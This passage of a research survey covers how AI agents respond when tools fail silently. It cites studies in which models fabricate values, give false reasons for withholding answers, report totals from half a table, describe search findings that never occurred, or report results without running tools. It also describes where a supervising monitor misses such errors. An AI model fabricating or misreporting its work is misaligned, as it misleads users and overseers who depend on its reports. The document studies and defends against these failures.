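Nemotron also gave no answer in 19 of the 51 runs that began with the decisive passages in its context. In those runs, it kept searching until it reached the limit of 20 rounds. The harness then removed the search tool and prompted it for a final answer, but it returned no text. When given the same passages without a search tool, it answered 89% of the questions correctly.

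## Tools that fail without saying so (2026)

A tool can return an empty page, an incomplete list, or an old copy instead of the current page, and still mark the call as successful. Unlike false search results, these failures give the agent no claim to check.

Suppose an agent has to report how many patients took part in a company's acne trials. The registry lists 12 trials with 1,430 patients. The agent requests the list in a single call, which goes wrong. The table shows five hypothetical outcomes.

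| Fault | What the model receives | What it may do next |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Status "error", no reply after 30 seconds | Try again |
| Permission denied | Status "error", access refused | Try another source or tell the user |
| Empty page | Status "ok", no text | Report that the company ran no trials |
| List cut off | Status "ok", 6 trials with 610 patients | Report 610 |
| Old copy | Status "ok", 9 trials with 1,120 patients | Report 1,120 |

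In the last two cases, the model adds correctly and every figure comes from the registry. The model can detect the fault only if the text shows that trials are missing.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), 90% of the tool faults are timeouts, server errors, rate limits or network errors, which the tool reports. The other 10% are partial, malformed or empty returns.

### What the model tells the user

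In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) studied what a model reports after a tool returns nothing usable. They wrote 1,024 requests for exact values, such as a bank balance or a patient's latest haemoglobin reading, covering 16 fictional internal systems. The model had to call the tool, which returned one of eight kinds of unusable output on every attempt. None of the tasks involved web research.

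A judge model gave each response one of four labels. Suppose the user asks for a balance and the tool returns "#Zx!!":

- In an honest report, the model explains that the service returned an unreadable value.
- In an unfaithful refusal, it withholds the balance but gives a false reason, such as having no access to balances.
- In a hedged response, it passes on a value with a warning.
- In a fabrication, it states a value without a warning. It may invent $4,182.30 or repeat "#Zx!!" as if that were the balance.

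The dishonest rate is the share of responses that are fabrications or unfaithful refusals. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 14.1% when the model was prompted to base its answer on the tool's value. The rate covers only the 688 requests that matched the tool's description, because a refusal could be truthful for the others.

| Fault | Status | Dishonest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
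| Timeout | error | 0.0% |
| Value redacted | ok | 45.3% |
| Value corrupted | ok | 23.3% |
| Information out of date | ok | 18.6% |
| Needed field missing | ok | 14.0% |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Text cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |

Whether the tool signalled the failure mattered far more than anything else in the test. The size of the effect is less certain, because the two highest rates may include many replies that only repeat "[REDACTED]" or "#Zx!!", which would mislead few readers. Without those two faults, the average rate for unsignalled failures is still about 11%, compared with zero for signalled ones. Only one response in 5,111 included any hedging.

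The fabrication rate was 10.2% with a neutral prompt that gave no instruction about tool outputs. Sethi and colleagues also ran three other models on a few of the prompts but reported only how their rates changed. Adding the instruction to rely on the tool's value raised fabrication by 17.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 15.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 6.2 for gpt-oss-120b.

They also read the standard prompts of nine frameworks for building agents. None included instructions for when a tool returns an error or an unusable result. The dishonest rate was 24.7% with CrewAI's prompt, 13.4% with LlamaIndex's and 12.1% with smolagents'. The first two figures come from a simpler test procedure, so they aren't directly comparable with the 14.1%.

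Some frameworks handle failures in code. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) lists several examples, including a Google plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times. But this code normally runs only when a tool returns an error, so it would miss an empty page returned with the status "ok".

### A status line before the answer

The best defence in Sethi and colleagues' test was telling the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" on a line before the answer. The model had to choose FAILED whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. The instruction cut the dishonest rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, with 92 responses improving and one getting worse. Telling the model to verify the output, without giving it a failure status to report, cut the rate only to 4.5% or 6.5%, depending on the version.

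Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs to be told what it can do instead of answering. The instruction also lists most of the faults in the benchmark, such as redacted placeholders and unreadable text, which may explain part of the gain. The same text helped less in the framework prompts. CrewAI's rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% on half of the systems, LlamaIndex's from 13.4% to 3.6% overall, and smolagents' from 12.1% to 5.8%.

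A harness can read the status line with a very simple program. When the model wrote FAILED, its answer was honest more than 99% of the time, and when it left out the line, it fabricated almost half the time. But every tool output in the benchmark was unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often the instruction makes a model reject good data.

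### Totals calculated from half the rows

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave agents 30 longer tasks. Each had a second route to the answer, so the agents could often recover when a tool failed. They worked with real files, databases and a local web server, but again did no web research. The researchers introduced nine kinds of fault and compared the final answers with the correct ones.

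| Agent | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

"Fabricated" here covers any wrong or unsupported answer the agent stated as fact, so it can include ordinary mistakes. In one example, a read returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the correct total was $48,750.

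Faults of this kind, which Kaynar and colleagues call partial success, led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs. When the system denied permission, 15.3% of runs ended in fabrication and 78.1% in an honest failure. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated least overall, but it still did so in 27.2% of its partial-success runs, which accounted for about 22 of its 29 fabricated answers.

This seems to contradict Sethi and colleagues, whose model was most honest about failures the tool didn't signal when the text was cut off. But in their test, the cut removed the one value the user had asked for. An agent can still get a total from half a sales table, so it has no obvious gap to report.

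Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the content of the output caused the difference by keeping the task and the point of failure the same and changing only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, about 20% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit denial. DeepSeek-V4's rate fell from 25% with partial data to 0% with a denial, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell only from 37% to 33%, so a clear signal does little to stop a weak agent from fabricating.

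Among faults that retrying couldn't fix, fabrication was also most common in runs where the agent had retried a visibly failing call at most once. It occurred in 20.7% of those runs, compared with 11.9% after two retries and 7.0% after three or more. Kaynar and colleagues take this as evidence that agents accept bad data when they first receive it, rather than inventing an answer after many failed attempts. The rates don't show that retrying reduces fabrication, because the low-retry group contains nearly all the runs with cut-off tables, the most misleading fault and one that never fails visibly.

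*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) also found that damaged outputs were the hardest problem for agents. Seven models succeeded on 97.9% of single-step tasks with simulated local tools when nothing was wrong. Their success rate fell to 91.8% when tool names and descriptions were confusing, 77.3% when requests were unclear, 68.8% when faults occurred during execution and 45.5% when outputs were damaged.

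When the output had lost some of its evidence, success was only 14.2%, but some of those tasks had no recoverable answer. A person examined 60 of them and could recover at least part of the answer in 41, including only 7 of the 20 most heavily damaged. The test required the original answer, so a model that correctly reported missing evidence would still have failed.

### A monitor that checks the agent's sources

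Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, which uses a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to supervise the agent once an error has appeared. Before the agent submits its answer, the monitor also runs up to four checks:

1. A program looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and objects if it finds none of them.
2. If the answer has no value to check, the program asks the agent to restate its result.
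3. For sums, averages and counts, the program repeats the calculation from the rows the agent retrieved. It does this before objecting under the first check, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output.
4. In the remaining cases, the model checks whether the agent has answered a different question.

The agent can revise its answer once after an objection. An earlier monitor, which only asked a model whether each answer was fabricated, rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones.

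With the new monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. But with partial success, fabrication was still 32.1%, down from 38.3%. The monitor misses errors like the $32,000 total because the program adds up only the rows that the agent received, gets the same total, and accepts the answer. Supervision doesn't help either, because it begins only after an error and the cut-off table produces none. In 224 of 324 partial-success runs, the monitor never acted.

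Telling the agent to report when data is unavailable and never invent values had the same weakness. This instruction lowered fabrication overall from 17.3% to 13.7%, but in runs with partial success the rate rose from 38% to 40%. Written reasoning appears to give the agent some chance to detect a gap, since removing it raised fabrication in those runs from 38% to 52%. To catch the error reliably, the agent or the monitor needs information from outside the returned rows, such as how many rows the table should have.

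### Retry, switch or stop

When a tool reports a failure, the agent still has to choose what to do. Retrying may fix a timeout, but if a page blocks access, the agent needs another source. If no source has the answer, the agent should stop and tell the user.

Even simple random failures cause trouble. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCE-Bench*, had Qwen3.5-122B-A10B fill gaps in course timetables while the test environment rejected each tool call with a probability of 0.1 or 0.3. Performance fell noticeably at 0.1 and further at 0.3, at every level of difficulty. If rejections are independent, three attempts at the higher rate succeed at least once with probability

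1 − 0.3³ = 0.973.

The information was therefore nearly always available. But the model averaged 156 steps per task across the benchmark, so even a rejection rate of 0.1 could mean about 16 rejections per task that it had to handle correctly.

*BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) added tool failures to tasks from customer-service and function-calling tests. About 40% of ordinary calls could fail until the task reached a limit. Some tasks could still be solved by retrying, and others only by switching tools. Success fell in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set. Giving a small Qwen model information about alternative tools and past recoveries raised its success by 20.0 points on tasks with timeouts and 25.0 points on tasks with server errors. Such information is of little use when the agent can't tell that it needs to recover. The gain was 8.5 points with partial data,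 and success fell by 4.6 points with factual errors.

Similar mistakes occur on the live web. FutureSearch's *How Deep Research Agents Fail* describes two tasks given to early commercial products. The first was to trace a claim about a shortage of cybersecurity workers, attributed to the website CyberSeek, to its original source. OpenAI's agent couldn't read the site's interactive map, gave up and named the wrong source. Perplexity's agent kept going and found the job-postings data behind the claim. On the second task, finding excess deaths per million in the UK, Perplexity's agent ran essentially the same search six times instead of turning to a dataset such as Our World in Data.

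These are individual cases from products that have since changed, but they show that neither "keep trying" nor "move on quickly" is a good general instruction. *MiroFlow* (2026) reports another kind of mistake in deep-research runs: agents took a missing file upload or a syntax error to mean that the data didn't exist, then invented answers. So an agent that gets an error message may still invent an answer on real research tasks, despite the 0.0% in Sethi and colleagues' test.

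### Services that ignore part of a request

Most of these tests used simulated faults. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looked for silent failures in live commercial data services from 27 suppliers. One people-search service found 28,417 matches for the job level "vp" at companies of a certain size. It found none for "vice_president" because it didn't recognise the term. When the company size was written as "51-200" instead of "51,200", it returned 160,884 people, exactly as many as with no size filter. The service marked all these calls as successful.

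The form of the documentation predicted whether a faulty call would fail silently. All 111 faulty calls led to an error when a program could check the accepted values, but 44 of 61 failed silently when only a written description gave the rule. These counts exclude variants that the service interpreted correctly.

Li and colleagues then had 12 models answer ordinary questions using these services. In 94 runs, the final tool output had no rows. In 41% of these runs, the model told the user that no such people or records existed, and in 12% it invented a figure. It tried another value in 11 runs but did not recover in any of them. One model answered from memory that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies.

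Listing the accepted values in the tool's machine-readable definition cut failures on the worst field from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. The researchers are affiliated with the company whose gateway they used, and the gateway's own checks produced 110 of the 111 errors. The results are good evidence for checking requests before sending them, but the 27 suppliers are not a random sample of the services agents use.

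A harness can also cause a silent failure even when every tool works. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested agents with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Depending on the model, the agents reported results without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs. This happened largely because the harness let a model write a tool call and a final answer together, then accepted the answer without running the call.

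### What a tool should return

These results suggest that a tool should return what it managed to retrieve along with a description of it. For the trial registry at the start of this section, a useful response might include the following.

| Field | Example | What it helps the agent detect |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Partial | A failure that looks like success |
| Amount returned | 6 of 12 trials | A total based on half the rows |
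| Filters applied | Company: yes; start date: ignored | An answer to a different question |
| Date of the copy | 3 May 2023 | Figures that are out of date |
| Cause | Length limit reached | Whether retrying could help |
| Next call | Request the list from trial 7 | How to get the rest |

If a value is missing, the tool should omit the field and report the failure in the status, because agents may repeat a placeholder as the answer. If a site or service doesn't provide a total or a date, the tool should mark it as unknown.

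Current standards only partly cover the reporting of tool failures. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools, has a flag for a failed call. In *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, Mehan (2026) caused 21 failures on ten live servers. Standard fields revealed 18 of them, but the other three looked like successes to a program that didn't read the returned text. No standard field gave the specific cause or showed whether repeating the call was safe.

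The next step suggested in an error message must also be something the agent can do. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested five OpenAI models on function-calling tasks. The agents completed 6% of tasks when a rate-limit error included the advice "Wait before retrying." and 88% when the message named the call to repeat. When a login had expired, advice to run a terminal command lowered GPT-6 Astra's success from 75% to 6%. The model had no terminal, but it had a login tool that would have solved the problem.

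Where the error message appears also matters. Woo and colleagues kept the failed call in the history and repeated the error, with advice, in a new user message. This raised success after explicit errors by 10.5 to 14.2 points on one benchmark, depending on model size. They found no measurable gain on a second benchmark, which mixed visible failures with silent corruption.

### When the tool doesn't know that it failed

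A search tool usually can't detect whether its results contain the answer, whereas a page reader can count the characters it removed. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested how agents would respond if a search tool could report that the answer was missing. They removed the pages needed for 557 questions from a collection of Wikipedia passages, then gave the agents either the remaining search results as usual or a message that the search had found nothing reliable. This setup is closer to web research than the two fabrication studies, although the collection was fixed and the questions were short.

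The table shows how often each agent abstained, averaged over two sets of questions.

| Agent | Ordinary results | Ordinary results, told in advance to abstain without evidence | "Nothing reliable found" | Same message, with advice to search again or answer "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% | 81% |
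| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% | 6% |

For the first three agents, the message worked much better than a general instruction in the prompt. A low-confidence warning above the usual results had almost no effect on the two agents tested with it, Qwen3-8B and Haiku.

Sonnet and Opus mostly answered from what they had learned in training. After the message, they answered 39% of the questions correctly without a supporting passage. Ignoring the message was therefore sometimes useful, but a reader would have had no source to check. Search-R1 abstained in about 1% of cases. In 72% of the cases where it answered wrongly after the message, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned.

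In this experiment the tool was told which questions had no answer in the collection. Practical detectors were much less accurate. The one that came closest used a language model to reject irrelevant passages. It reported failure on 61% to 71% of the unanswerable questions, but also on 28% to 36% of the answerable ones. An agent that acts on these reports loses those answers.
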